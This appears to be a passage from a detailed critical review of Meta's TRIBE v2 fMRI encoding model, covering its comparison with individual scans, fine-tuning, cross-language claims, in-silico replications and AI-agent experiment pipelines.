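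It also shows that TRIBE v2 is not the only model to score higher than a typical person's scan. In primary auditory cortex, the smaller model reached a correlation of about 0.55 with the group response, while individuals averaged about 0.27. In the frontal pole, at the very front of the brain, a version that covers the whole cortex also scored nearly twice as high as individuals, with 0.074 against 0.039. But a correlation of 0.074 accounts for only about half of 1 per cent of the variance, so a model can outscore a typical individual and still predict very little of the group response.

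### Why a prediction can beat a scan

A simple model of a scan explains how this is possible. At one place in the brain, let person $i$'s recorded signal be

$$y_i(t) = s(t) + e_i(t)$$

where $s$ is the response that everyone shares and $e_i$ is everything else in that person's scan, such as scanner noise, heartbeat and passing thoughts. Assume that $e_i$ is unrelated to $s$ and to the same term in other people's scans. If the whole signal has a variance of 1 and the shared part has a variance of $\rho$, the correlation between the scan and the shared response is

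$$\text{corr}(y_i, s) = \frac{\text{cov}(y_i, s)}{\sqrt{1}\,\sqrt{\rho}} = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{\rho}} = \sqrt{\rho}$$

As a hypothetical example, suppose that the shared response makes up 4 per cent of the variance in each scan, and that a model's predictions have a correlation of 0.4 with the shared response. Each scan has a correlation of $\sqrt{0.04} = 0.2$ with the shared response. The model's correlation is twice as high, although the model explains only 16 per cent of the variance in that response.

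To find how many people's scans, averaged together, would match a model with correlation $m$, we can set the earlier formula for an average of $n$ scans equal to $m$ and solve for $n$:

$$\sqrt{\frac{n\rho}{1+(n-1)\rho}} = m \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n = \frac{m^2(1-\rho)}{\rho\,(1-m^2)}$$

With $\rho = 0.04$ and $m = 0.4$, the answer is 4.6, so an average of about five scans would equal the model.

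| Estimate of the shared response (illustrative) | Correlation with it | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| One person's scan | 0.20 | 4% |
| The model | 0.40 | 16% |
| Average of 5 scans | 0.42 | 17% |
| Average of 20 scans | 0.67 | 45% |
| Average of 176 scans | 0.94 | 88% |

The model learned from scans that were just as noisy, but most of that noise has no consistent relation to the film or story, so the model cannot learn to predict it. Its output is therefore smoother than any of those scans. The Decoder calls the output an "adjusted average response".

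Moussa and Toneva also point out that a model's prediction contains no individual noise. They add that a prediction can score higher than individual scans when the group is small, because the group average is then noisy too. But in the simple model above, a noisy average lowers the prediction's score and the individual scans' scores by nearly the same proportion, so the prediction scores higher mainly because each individual's scan is noisy.

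A typical individual's scan is therefore an easy baseline to beat. A harder test would split the group in two and measure how well one half's average predicts the other's. With the illustrative numbers, the averages of two halves of 88 people would have a correlation of 0.79, about twice the model's score. d'Ascoli and colleagues don't report this comparison, which would show how much of the shared response the model still misses.

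### What makes one brain different counts as noise

The test treats every difference between people as noise. If one viewer finds a scene frightening and the rest find it funny, her scan will match the group average less well, even if the scanner recorded her response perfectly.

To separate real individual differences from noise, we can add a third term to the model of a scan:

$$y_i(t) = s(t) + d_i(t) + e_i(t)$$

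Here $d_i$ is the part of the response that is particular to person $i$ and would recur if they could see the film again under the same conditions, while $e_i$ now contains only noise. This person's true response is $s + d_i$. If $d_i$ has a variance of $\delta$ and is unrelated to the model's prediction, then

$$\text{corr}(\text{scan},\, s+d_i) = \sqrt{\rho+\delta}, \qquad \text{corr}(\text{model},\, s+d_i) = m\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{\rho+\delta}}$$

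Suppose the shared part is still 4 per cent of the variance and the personal part is 6 per cent. The scan then correlates at 0.32 with this person's true response, and the model at 0.25. The scan is therefore the better estimate of this person's response, although the model still estimates the average response better. With the other numbers unchanged, the scan is better for this person whenever the personal part exceeds 4 per cent.

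The size of the personal part probably varies across the brain. Moussa and Toneva measured how well each person's scan matched the group average, first with that person included in the average and then without. Leaving the person out changed the match little in early auditory areas but sharply reduced it in higher language areas such as the inferior frontal gyrus and the angular gyrus. They interpret the drop as a sign of responses specific to each person.

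Noise could produce the same pattern, because a person's scan always has something in common with an average that includes it. This overlap matters more in brain areas where people's responses have less in common, even if the rest of the signal is pure noise. Some of the difference seems real, since adapting their model with a few minutes of a person's own data helped most in these higher areas. Individual scans also match the group poorly there, so they are easiest to beat where people may differ most.

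### Planning a study without replacing it

d'Ascoli and colleagues conclude that the model "could readily be used for piloting naturalistic studies". A pilot is a small trial run before the main experiment. For example, a laboratory studying how people follow stories might run ten film clips through the model and choose the two with the most distinct predicted responses in language areas. If a prediction is worth about five scans, as in the example, this could save some scanner time.

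The main experiment would still need volunteers because, with the illustrative numbers, 20 scans estimate the average response much better than the model does. Noise in the scans also tends to cancel out as more people take part, whereas running the model again repeats the same mistakes. If the model consistently underestimates the response to a certain kind of scene, a researcher who relies on it may discard the clip that would have worked best.

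This could happen in practice. In the colour experiment of *Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?* (2026), the model's predictions matched the direction of the earlier fMRI results in seven of nine brain areas, but not in the other two.

The group prediction is even less suited to replacing a scan of a particular person. A doctor examining a patient wants to know how that patient's brain differs from the average, and the default prediction leaves out those differences.

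### Headlines that went further

The Decoder began its article by writing that the model often matched the typical response "better than any single person's scan". The researchers claimed only that it did better than most individuals. The body of the article describes the comparison correctly.

Other coverage left out that the claim is about the typical response. Martin's *Meta's TRIBE v2 Predicts Brain Activity from fMRI Data*, which its publisher labels as AI-generated, has a headline describing the model as "Surpassing Real Scan Accuracy". The article attributes the phrase "more accurate than a real brain scan" to an announcement on social media. It suggests that the claim probably refers to a prediction with less noise, but it also describes the model as predicting the responses of "a new, unseen individual". The test compared the model's predictions with individual people's scans only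 on how closely each matched the group average. Meta's announcement on its website doesn't compare the model with real scans.

TRIBE v2 learned entirely from fMRI recordings and predicts the same slow blood-oxygen signal that fMRI measures. The researchers also needed real scans to test it, because the group response is an average of scans. But the newsletter *Meta Open-Sources TRIBE v2* describes the result under the heading "Outperforming Physical Reality", and its full title says the model simulates brain activity "Beyond fMRI Capabilities".

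## How well does it carry over to new individuals and new languages?

TRIBE v2 predicts new people's brain responses better after brief training on their own scans. How well it works in new languages is unknown. Meta says the model can make predictions for languages absent from its training, but has published no results broken down by language.

### Half of each new person's scans

The default prediction leaves out differences between people. To capture them, d'Ascoli and colleagues fine-tuned the model for one pass on half of each new person's recordings, up to an hour, and tested it on the rest. Judging by the average length of the recordings, the training half was about 14 minutes per person in Narratives, 30 in the Human Connectome Project, 48 in *Le Petit Prince* and 56 in the Naturalistic Neuroimaging Database.

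Fine-tuning improved the predictions for individuals in all four datasets ($q < 0.0001$), but the researchers don't say in the text by how much. The improvement was consistent, but it may have been small. With the 321 people in Narratives, a paired t-test can reach that level of significance when the average gain is only about a fifth of the standard deviation of the gains.

The fine-tuned model also scored two to four times as high as a linear model trained from scratch on each person. This is probably the "several-fold" improvement in the paper's abstract. The text again gives no scores, which makes the ratio hard to interpret, since a threefold improvement could be a rise from 0.02 to 0.06 or from 0.1 to 0.3.

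### Why the linear model was at a disadvantage

TRIBE v2 was trained on hundreds of hours of other people's scans before fine-tuning, while the linear model was trained only on the new person's data. If its layers were the same size as TRIBE v2's, the linear model had about 40 million weights to fit: 4 million in the projectors, 12 million in the convolution and 24 million in the output layer. For a typical Narratives listener, it had about 820 seconds of scans to fit them.

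The linear model also seems to have lacked ridge regression's penalty on large weights, which matters most when data are scarce. d'Ascoli and colleagues say they trained it under the same conditions as TRIBE v2, which had no such penalty. Stopping the training early would have given some protection against overfitting, but they don't compare the linear model with ordinary ridge regression.

The two- to four-fold gain therefore reflects both pretraining and the transformer, and perhaps also the missing penalty. The researchers could have isolated the transformer's contribution by training the linear model on the same 25 people and then fine-tuning it on the same new data. They did pretrain a linear model, but they report only its zero-shot scores, in a chart without printed values. Since even the linear model benefits from training on many people, pretraining would probably have narrowed the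 gap.

For a laboratory with half an hour of scans per person, the comparison is still a good argument for adapting an existing model rather than fitting its own, though not necessarily for using a transformer.

### RABBiT, a smaller model for speech

In July 2026, Moussa and Toneva published RABBiT, the speech model that predicted group responses in language areas better than TRIBE v2. They trained it on the soundtrack of *Friends* and about 39 hours of scans from each of six Courtois NeuroMod volunteers. It has 12.9 million trainable weights, compared with about 177 million in the public TRIBE v2.

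RABBiT starts with Wav2Vec 2.0, an existing speech model that produces 50 embeddings per second. Moussa and Toneva adjusted this model during training so that its embeddings would predict brain activity better. They call this brain-tuning. A small transformer then learns which moments of the speech matter for each of 30 brain regions. From those moments, the model works out how strongly to apply each of the region's shared and personal spatial patterns. The predicted activity at vertex $v$ for person $s$ is

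$$\hat{y}_{s,v}(t) = \sum_{m=1}^{100} a_m(t)\,P_{m,v} + \sum_{r=1}^{15} b_r(t)\,D_{s,r,v}$$

where $P_{m,v}$ is the value of shared pattern $m$ at that vertex, $D_{s,r,v}$ is the value of the person's own pattern $r$, and $a_m(t)$ and $b_r(t)$ are the strengths of the patterns at time $t$. For someone new, the model uses the average of the six training volunteers' personal patterns.

Brain-tuning appears to matter most for RABBiT's zero-shot performance, which fell to about 60 per cent of its original level without it. Switching to a speech model more than three times as large made almost no difference. This suggests that TRIBE v2 might also improve if its developers adapted the embedding models instead of leaving them frozen.

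To adapt RABBiT to a new listener, Moussa and Toneva keep the spatial patterns fixed and retrain only the layers that set the strengths $b_r(t)$, which have about 115,000 weights across all regions. Fine-tuning TRIBE v2 does nearly the opposite, because everyone shares the same 128 signals over time and each person gets a separate spatial pattern for each signal.

The RABBiT experiments suggest that a direct output layer for each person works less well when there is little data. The researchers tested a version of RABBiT with such layers, which is closer to TRIBE v2's design. After five minutes of a new listener's data, its average correlation in language areas fell from 0.136 to 0.118, while the standard RABBiT rose from 0.139 to about 0.148. The gap then narrowed gradually, to 0.005 after 40 minutes. With so little data, a large personal layer can easily learn noise. TRIBE v2 avoided an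 overall loss in d'Ascoli and colleagues' tests, perhaps because they had reduced the size of that layer and trained for a single pass.

### How the advantage shrinks with more data

Moussa and Toneva also compared RABBiT with a ridge regression that was fitted to the same person's data and used embeddings from an unadapted speech model. Listeners heard a 56-minute story. The researchers used 5 to 40 minutes of it for adaptation and a later part for testing. The table gives the correlations computed after averaging the signal within each language region.

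| Data from the new person | RABBiT | Ridge regression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.176 | 0.068 | 2.6 |
| 10 minutes | 0.179 | 0.087 | 2.1 |
| 20 minutes | 0.186 | 0.116 | 1.6 |
| 30 minutes | 0.193 | 0.134 | 1.4 |
| 40 minutes | 0.204 | 0.152 | 1.3 |

RABBiT gains relatively little from the extra data because it starts with a good estimate of the shared response, whereas ridge regression has to learn everything from the new person's data. A several-fold lead over a model trained from scratch may therefore be mostly due to how little data that model had.

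The linear model's score also depends on which features it uses. In another comparison, covering auditory and language regions, Moussa and Toneva measured every score relative to RABBiT's zero-shot level. After 40 minutes, RABBiT was 56 per cent above that level. Ridge regression was 26 per cent above it with features from layer 12 of the speech model and 47 per cent above it with features from layer 8, so using layer 8 cut RABBiT's lead from 30 percentage points to 9.

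These results concern a different model, so they don't show how large TRIBE v2's lead over a well-fitted ridge regression would be. Moussa and Toneva also didn't fine-tune TRIBE v2 on the same listeners, so no one knows which model adapts better to a new person.

### Does fine-tuning capture the person?

d'Ascoli and colleagues describe fine-tuning as a way to model "subject specificities". But a gain from fine-tuning could also come from adapting to the study. The new volunteers lay in a different scanner, and another team prepared their scans. In the Naturalistic Neuroimaging Database, each person watched only one film, so the training and test halves came from the same film. The model could have improved by learning how viewers in general respond to that film's voices, music or pace. RABBiT's test has the same limitation, because its adaptation and test data came from a single story.

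Neither paper reports whether a model fine-tuned on one person predicts that person's remaining scans better than it predicts those of others in the same study. This simple comparison would show whether the model has learned something about the individual or only about the study. RABBiT's larger gains in higher language areas, where responses seem to vary most between people, fit with individual learning but are less direct evidence than this comparison would be.

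### How fair was RABBiT's test against TRIBE v2?

Neither model was trained on data from the listeners in the zero-shot comparison. Moussa and Toneva count 324 participants, but they explain in their appendix that each "participant" is a pairing of a person with a story or audiobook, so someone who heard two stories counts twice.

The lack of video put TRIBE v2 at some disadvantage, but there was none to supply because the listeners saw no film. d'Ascoli and colleagues had trained their model to cope with missing inputs, and they tested it on speech in the same way. It's fair to conclude that a specialist model can beat TRIBE v2 on speech, but we can't conclude anything about films from this result.

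Splitting the audio into pieces of about 62 seconds may have done more harm. The paper doesn't say whether the transcript also restarted with each piece. If it did, the language model would have had at most about 150 words of context at normal speaking speed, instead of 1,024.

The timing of the predictions is another possible problem. Moussa and Toneva report shifting RABBiT's predictions by three scans, or 4.5 seconds, for one Narratives story and by two for another. They say they evaluated all the models on a calibrated timescale, but they list these shifts only for RABBiT and its variants. They checked that a shift of one scan doesn't remove RABBiT's lead, but that wouldn't rule out a larger timing error. A serious error is less likely, though, because TRIBE v2's scores across the whole cortex fell within the range that Meta's team had published.

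### The claim about new languages

In its announcement, Meta says TRIBE v2 enables "zero-shot predictions for new subjects, languages, and tasks". The model learned language only from English speech, so the *Le Petit Prince* dataset was a good test of the claim about languages. Of its 112 listeners, 49 heard the story in English and 63 heard it in Chinese or French.

d'Ascoli and colleagues report a single result for the whole dataset. Neither their paper nor the instructions on GitHub give results by language. The combined result can't settle the matter, because the model could outscore most of the 112 individuals by beating all 49 English speakers and only eight of the other 63.

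The researchers also reran some language experiments from Individual Brain Charting, which had used French sentences, but they translated the sentences into English before converting them to speech. The model's predictions for those experiments therefore don't show that it can handle French.

Transfer between languages is plausible, because the brain's language areas are in much the same places whichever language a person speaks. But TRIBE v2 predicts activity from embeddings, so its predictions can work in Chinese only if a Chinese sentence produces embeddings similar to those of an English sentence with the same meaning.

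### What happens when language models change language

In *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) studied the same 112 listeners. They used ridge regression to predict activity in the brain's language areas from the embeddings of seven language models. For each language, they fitted the regression on eight of the nine parts of the audiobook and tested it on the remaining one. The table gives the correlations for three of the models.

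| Language model | English listeners | Chinese listeners | French listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B (about 90% English training text) | 0.213 | 0.117 | 0.171 |
| Baichuan2-7B (about 55% Chinese) | 0.149 | 0.198 | 0.131 |
| XLM-R (multilingual) | 0.208 | 0.191 | 0.197 |
| Estimated noise ceiling | 0.251 | 0.234 | 0.243 |

LLaMA-2 and Baichuan2 have the same architecture and size and differ mainly in their training text. Each did best for listeners of its main language. Different laboratories scanned the three groups, but differences in scan quality couldn't have made one model best in English and the other best in Chinese, because poorer scans from one laboratory would have lowered both models' scores for that group.

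Guo and colleagues also argue that grammatical differences between languages reduce the match, even after accounting for training text. The evidence for this is much weaker because it comes from only three languages. They write in their abstract that Baichuan2 did worst in English, but in their results it did worst in French, even though French is slightly closer to Chinese than English is on their measure of grammar.

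In these tests, the researchers fitted a new regression for each language. TRIBE v2's task is harder because it must apply what it learned from English speech to the new language without refitting. Guo and colleagues tried this too. With XLM-R's embeddings, a regression fitted to English listeners scored 0.151 for French listeners and 0.109 for Chinese listeners, about 77 and 57 per cent of the scores from regressions fitted to those languages.

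The loss was greater with LLaMA-2. The English regression reached 85 per cent of the noise ceiling for English listeners, 52 per cent for French and 31 per cent for Chinese. Some of the drop may come from the change in people and scanners rather than language. Testing the English regression on a separate group of English listeners would show how much, but the researchers don't report such a test. TRIBE v2 uses a newer Llama model along with an audio model, so its losses could be quite different.

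A broader 2025 study by Andrea de Varda and colleagues gives more grounds for optimism. According to Guo and colleagues, it found that encoding models built on multilingual language models transfer to new languages without refitting, across 21 languages. But the study used only about four and a half minutes of material, one part of it had just two or three participants per language, and it tested only multilingual models.

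These studies make it plausible that TRIBE v2 works to some extent in other languages, though probably less well than in English. Confirming this would require testing the model itself in other languages, and RABBiT's evaluation used only English speech.

d'Ascoli and colleagues could test Meta's claim by dividing their existing *Le Petit Prince* results by language. They would also need to report language areas separately from auditory cortex, which responds to the sound of speech even when the listener doesn't understand it. In Guo and colleagues' results for LLaMA-2, the share of the noise ceiling fell from 80 per cent in English to 32 per cent in Chinese in the inferior frontal gyrus, but only from 91 to 59 per cent in the posterior temporal lobe. An average over the whole cortex could hide a failure of that kind.

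## Can it reproduce classic brain-scanning experiments?

TRIBE v2 reproduces the broad results of several classic experiments, including the separate responses of visual cortex to faces, places, bodies and written words. It fails on experiments that map the brain's responses to an object's position in view or a tone's pitch. All these comparisons use existing findings, and none of the researchers tested a new prediction in a scanner.

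### Functional localizers

A functional localizer is a short scan that finds a particular area in one person's brain. Researchers use it because an area such as the fusiform face area is in a slightly different place in everyone. They show the person faces and another category, such as objects, and subtract the response to objects from the response to faces. Much of visual cortex responds to any picture, so the subtraction cancels that shared activity. The resulting contrast map shows the places that respond more to faces.

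*An efficient multifunction fMRI localizer for high-level visual, auditory, and cognitive regions* describes several standard localizer experiments. One takes 16 minutes and compares faces, scenes, objects and scrambled objects. Another takes 10 minutes and compares written sentences with sequences of nonwords to locate language regions. A third uses written stories about characters in physical or emotional pain. Volunteers also perform a task, such as pressing a button when an image repeats or rating a character's suffering, but TRIBE v2 cannot perform tasks.

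d'Ascoli and colleagues took their experiments from Individual Brain Charting, a project that scans the same few people on a wide range of tasks. Pinho, Amadon and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Individual Brain Charting, a high-resolution fMRI dataset for cognitive mapping*, with the aim of building an atlas of what each part of the brain does. According to *Individual Brain Charting dataset extension, third release for movie watching and retinotopy*, the project covers twelve people. Its images and task materials are public, so Meta's team could give the model many of the same stimuli and compare its contrast maps with the volunteers' average.

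### Faces, places, bodies and written words

For the vision test, d'Ascoli and colleagues turned each photograph into a motionless one-second video. They presented the images in random order, one every eight seconds, and used the model's default prediction for an average person. Predicted activity rose along the underside of the visual system and peaked five seconds after each image appeared.

They then took the predicted response at five seconds for one category and subtracted the average response to the others. For category $a$ at vertex $v$, with $K$ categories, the contrast is

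$$C_a(v) = \hat{y}_a(v,5) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{b\neq a}\hat{y}_b(v,5)$$

If the predicted response at a vertex is 0.3 for faces and 0.1 for every other category, the face contrast there is 0.2. A vertex with a predicted response of 0.3 for every category has a face contrast of zero, even though its response to faces is just as strong.

The maps showed the expected area for each category: the fusiform face area for faces, the parahippocampal place area for places, the extrastriate body area for bodies and the visual word-form area for written characters. This is an achievement for a model that learned from films and stories. Its training data included no briefly displayed photographs, and it had no labels indicating which images contained faces.

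The timing of the peak is weaker evidence, because it largely reflects the five-second delay that the researchers built into training.

To measure the match, d'Ascoli and colleagues divided the cortex into 360 parcels, averaged each map within every parcel and correlated the predicted values with the real ones. In the text, they describe the correlations as significant but don't give their values. With 360 parcels, even a correlation of about 0.10 could be significant. Neighbouring parcels also tend to have similar values, which makes a chance match more likely than a standard test assumes. The researchers don't describe a correction for this.

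Two details of the method are also unclear. The methods section describes the simple subtraction above, but according to a figure caption, the team fitted a statistical model to the predicted time series and converted the results to z-scores. The list that matches brain areas to parcels has nine areas but only eight parcels, so readers can't be sure which parcel represents the place area or the word-form area.

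### Speech, sentences and stories of pain

The language experiments needed more changes because TRIBE v2 takes in language as speech. The researchers replaced the written French material with English translations read by a synthetic voice. For ten-word sentences, the predicted response began in primary auditory cortex after three seconds, then spread through the language areas.

| Comparison | What the model received | Where it predicted a stronger response |
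|---|---|---|
| Speech and non-speech parts of a film | Clips from the Algonauts films | Auditory association cortex, and to a lesser degree the superior temporal sulcus and Broca's area |
| Speech and natural sounds | Recordings, eight seconds apart | The same areas |
| Emotional and physical pain | Translated sentences in a synthetic voice | The temporo-parietal junction and middle temporal gyrus |
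| Sentences and word lists | Translated text in a synthetic voice | The left hemisphere, including the temporo-parietal junction |
| Complex and simple sentences | Translated text in a synthetic voice | The left hemisphere, including Broca's area |

For these contrasts, d'Ascoli and colleagues used a general linear model, the standard method for analysing fMRI experiments. It estimates how strongly each condition contributes to the signal at a vertex:

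$$y_v(t) = \sum_c \beta_{v,c}\,x_c(t) + \varepsilon_v(t)$$

Here $x_c(t)$ is the response expected over time if the vertex reacts to condition $c$, and $\beta_{v,c}$ is the strength of that reaction. The contrast between sentences and word lists is the difference between their $\beta$ values. Dividing this difference by its uncertainty gives a z-score.

The pattern of z-scores can be compared between the model and volunteers, but the sizes of the z-scores mean different things. In a human experiment, the uncertainty comes from scanner noise and differences between people. TRIBE v2 always gives the same output for the same input, so its leftover variation $\varepsilon$ contains neither of these.

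Converting the text to speech also changes what some of these experiments test. In the original sentence experiment, volunteers read words flashed one after another. A synthetic voice may give a sentence a natural melody and a word list a flat one, so the two differ in sound as well as grammar. Translation is a particular problem for comparing complex and simple sentences, because the English version may not be complex in the same way as the French original. The results show that the model predicts roughly the right areas for these English recordings, but they are weaker evidence that it does so because of grammar.

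### How much the matches prove

The film comparison is the weakest of the five. Individual Brain Charting's film was not available to download, so d'Ascoli and colleagues compared parts of the Algonauts films with and without speech. Those films are also in the model's training data, and the researchers don't say whether they used only clips held back from training. The model may have learned from real brain responses to the same clips it was tested on. The comparison still involves a new group of volunteers, but it doesn't show that the model can handle new material. The comparison of speech with natural sounds does not have this problem and picks out the same areas.

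All the findings were well known before Meta built the model, so they are a sensible first check. A model that put the face area in the wrong place would be useless for planning experiments. However, the researchers knew what each map should look like when they chose the tasks, time point and comparison method. They also judged the agreement partly by eye, describing a "qualitative match" for vision and "striking qualitative agreement" for language.

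D'Ascoli and colleagues ran only some of the experiments from Individual Brain Charting, so the choice of tasks also matters. The Decoder reported that the model found the known visual areas "every time", which is true of the four categories in the paper. But the project's third release also includes four tasks that map the visual field onto the cortex. The researchers left these out, and had already warned that the model discards information about where things appear in the picture.

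The TRIBE v2 paper also doesn't report how the linear baseline does on the same localizers. This older kind of encoding model might find the face area just as well, because the video embeddings probably already separate faces from buildings. The experiments therefore support in-silico testing with encoding models in general more than they support TRIBE v2's particular design.

### Motion, position and pitch

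The most careful outside test is *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model*, in which Jakub Strawa wrote down his hypotheses before running the model. He gave TRIBE v2 the stimuli that laboratories use to map the senses: rotating checkerboard wedges, expanding rings, moving and still dots, and tones that sweep up and down. He then analysed the predictions as if they were brain scans.

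He first tested his analysis on two artificial models. He had built maps of the visual field and of pitch into one, and the analysis found both. The other had neither map, and the analysis found none, apart from a weak and inconsistent trace of distance from the centre of view. If the analysis finds no map in TRIBE v2, the method is therefore unlikely to be at fault.

The model did very well on motion. Strawa ranked all the vertices by how much more they responded to moving dots than to still ones. Of the top 1 per cent, 22 per cent were in MT+, a motion area that covers 0.42 per cent of the cortex.

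TRIBE v2 failed to reproduce how the visual cortex responds to the position of what a person sees. Each side of the cortex responds mainly to the opposite half of the view, but the model's predictions showed almost no such preference. The effect size was 0.05, compared with 2.73 in the artificial model with a built-in map. The predicted map of angles around the centre of view had a correlation of −0.02 with a standard human map.

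TRIBE v2 also failed to reproduce how real auditory cortex responds to pitch, with neighbouring patches preferring different pitches. The reason is still unknown. Strawa's tones covered five octaves, from 175 hertz to 5.6 kilohertz, but the middle half of the preferred pitches across the model's auditory vertices fell within 0.14 octaves of each other. There was also no gradient along primary auditory cortex. Making all the tones equally loud to a human listener didn't change the result.

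The audit also shows how easily a single simulated experiment can mislead. With the original rings, the model's map of distance from the centre of view correlated at −0.13 with the human map. When Strawa changed the size or shape of the rings, the correlation rose to between 0.44 and 0.76. A researcher who had started with different rings might have reported that the model contains this map. Strawa thinks the model is more likely responding to some overall property of the image that changes with the rings.

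Removing the silent soundtrack from the videos reduced the share of top motion vertices in MT+ from 22 to 11 per cent. The motion effect was still strong, but a silent track and no track should be equivalent for an experimenter.

Strawa concludes that researchers can use the model for experiments about what is in a picture or sound, such as faces or motion, but not for experiments about position or pitch. His results support this rule for the features he and Meta's team tested, but other features would need their own checks.

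### Images made to drive one brain area

A localizer finds which brain area responds to a given set of pictures. Feature visualization does the reverse, searching for the picture that most activates a given area. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) applies this method to seven visual areas. Unlike a localizer, it tests the model without researchers choosing the categories in advance.

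The method begins with random noise and makes small changes to the image over 3,000 steps, each of which should reduce the following quantity:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{v\in R}\hat{y}_v \;+\; \frac{1}{|\bar{R}|}\sum_{v\in \bar{R}}\hat{y}_v \;+\; 0.001\,\lVert S\rVert^2$$

$R$ is the set of vertices in the chosen area, $\bar{R}$ is the rest of the cortex, and $S$ describes the image as a sum of waves. The first term rewards activity in the chosen area. The second penalises activity elsewhere, and without it the search tends to find images that activate many areas at once. The third discourages very fine texture.

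Bladon and Bent ran the search five times for each area and kept the image with the highest predicted activity. The table also gives the increase over images of random noise.

| Area | Predicted activity | Increase over noise | What the images look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 0.155 | 0.179 | Small edges and swirls |
| V2 | 0.138 | 0.143 | Similar, with more junctions |
| V3 | 0.179 | 0.183 | Larger patterns |
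| V4 | 0.292 | 0.248 | Curves two to three times the scale of V1's |
| MT (motion) | 0.490 | 0.700 | Streaks, like a long-exposure photograph |
| Fusiform face area | 0.339 | 0.359 | Eyes, noses and jaw outlines |
| Parahippocampal place area | 0.266 | 0.237 | Parallel lines |

The progression from V1 to V4 fits what neuroscientists know, which is that later areas respond to larger and more complex patterns. The face-like images are even more persuasive, because the search used no photographs or separate image generator that might have introduced a face. The motion result is surprising because every image was still.

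The images designed for the place area were a partial failure. They were the most consistent of all, but they were line patterns unrecognisable as a street or a room. V3 was a less obvious failure, because the image designed for it produced more predicted activity in V4 (0.251) than in V3 (0.179).

These descriptions are the researchers' own interpretations, and they knew which area each image was for. They also replaced one of the five face images in their main figure with the clearest face the method had produced. In a stricter test, people who don't know the target areas would sort the images.

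The best face image produced about four times as much predicted activity as a photograph of a real face (0.339 against 0.080). Bladon and Bent don't conclude that it is a better face. The search probably found a pattern that suits the video model inside TRIBE v2 unusually well. They compared it with only one photograph, so the exact ratio doesn't mean much.

### A study of data charts

Localizers use sharply different categories, but researchers often want to compare two things that are much more alike. For example, in *Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?* (September 2026), Erfan Nasirzadeh Orang and Zack While of Youngstown State University reran a 2018 experiment in which 20 people in a scanner answered questions about charts. Some charts showed data as bubbles and others as a three-dimensional surface.

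The researchers obtained the original charts, 60 matched pairs in colour and 60 in greyscale, and turned each chart into a silent three-second video. They subtracted the predicted response to each bubble chart from the response to its matching surface chart and averaged the differences. They then checked each place in the cortex where the human study had found a difference, to see whether the model predicted a stronger response to the same chart type. Each set of 120 images took about an hour on one graphics processor.

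It did so in 11 of 14 places. If each were a coin toss, a result at least that good would happen about 3 per cent of the time. But several of the places are close together or appear in both halves of the study, so the 14 results aren't independent.

Nasirzadeh Orang and While describe the agreement as concentrated in perceptual regions. A count of their results by region shows that this is true of the size of the predicted differences but not of their direction.

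| Part of the brain | Places compared | Same direction as in people | Size of predicted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occipital and fusiform (vision) | 8 | 7 | 0.019 to 0.142 |
| Frontal | 5 | 4 | 0.011 to 0.021 |
| Parietal | 1 | 0 | 0.038 |

The frontal differences are tiny. For comparison, 95 per cent of the model's predicted values for an ordinary film clip lay between −0.35 and 0.54. Most of the frontal differences are in the right direction, but at this size they provide little evidence about whether the model captures anything there.

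One likely reason is that the volunteers had a question to answer and the model didn't. The volunteers saw the same question with both charts in a pair, so the subtraction should have cancelled the activity from reading it. But a question may be harder to answer from one chart than the other, and that difference in effort would show up in the volunteers' scans but not in the model's predictions.

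There is no settled way to give TRIBE v2 a task. It doesn't process a written question in an image as language. The researchers could have added a spoken question, but that would simulate someone hearing it rather than reading it. Even if the model processed the question correctly, its training data came from people who were mostly just watching and listening, so the data includes little of the brain activity involved in working out an answer.

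The missing task doesn't easily explain every error. In the colour experiment, people's left superior parietal lobule responded more to bubble charts than to surface charts, but the model predicted the opposite. This area is often involved in judging where things are, so the model's weakness on position may have contributed. The researchers recommend TRIBE v2 as a supplementary tool for comparing how designs affect perception, and their results support little more than that.

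### Experiments run by AI agents

Because a simulated scan takes seconds, AI agents can run many experiments on a brain model without human help. Three projects from the second half of 2026 tried this.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science*, present Brain Researcher, a system that makes AI agents record each choice in a brain-imaging analysis. They used it to study how TRIBE v2's audio layers represent natural sounds. The agent compared many pairs of sound categories and found the largest change between early and late layers for tools and voices, but this result varied across sound collections. It therefore proposed speech and tools as the pair instead, because they moved closer together in later layers more consistently.

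A researcher approved the idea and froze the hypothesis and analysis so nobody could change them after seeing the new results. The system then ran the test on three new sets of 48 sounds, matched on seven acoustic measurements. Speech and tools moved closer together in 11 of 12 comparisons, and all three sets met the criterion fixed in advance. In a further test, three of four unused sound collections showed the same pattern, but the result was inconclusive after statistical correction ($p = 0.40$).

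Freezing the analysis makes this more rigorous than most in-silico work. But the finding is about the model's internal representations, and Chen and colleagues collected no brain data to test whether human brains do the same. Their paper also gives a reason to keep humans involved. In a separate study of schizophrenia, an agent counted results in the wrong direction as support for a hypothesis. The automated review missed the mistake, and a person found it by reading the code.

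*Braintree* (Deb, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automates more of the process with an agent that takes a hypothesis, reads the literature, designs an experiment and creates the images. It then runs the experiment on models of human visual cortex and uses the results to plan the next one. The agent reproduced published findings with the original images, then tested whether they held for new images it created. It also searched for images that would distinguish two brain areas with similar responses, or two models of the same area. Experiments it designed using only two models also revealed differences among a much wider set of models.

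That last result is the most useful for planning real scans. Scanning people while they view an image can show which of two models is better only if the models predict different responses to that image.

*EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI agents draw scientific conclusions from simulated experiments. It has 26 problems from six fields, and TRIBE v2 is one of two simulators for the ten neuroscience problems. The best agents scored 47 per cent at predicting data, close to the 49 per cent scored by human scientists. The best score for scientific insight was 42 per cent, against 70 for the humans. These figures cover all 26 problems, so they don't show how well agents do with TRIBE v2 in particular, but they suggest that access to simulated experiments won't automatically lead to good explanations.

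### Has anyone confirmed a new prediction in people?

None of these researchers reports scanning people to test a new prediction from TRIBE v2. The localizer and chart studies compared the model with existing results, and Strawa used published brain maps. Deb and colleagues say tests on the human brain would come after Braintree has picked out the most informative experiments.

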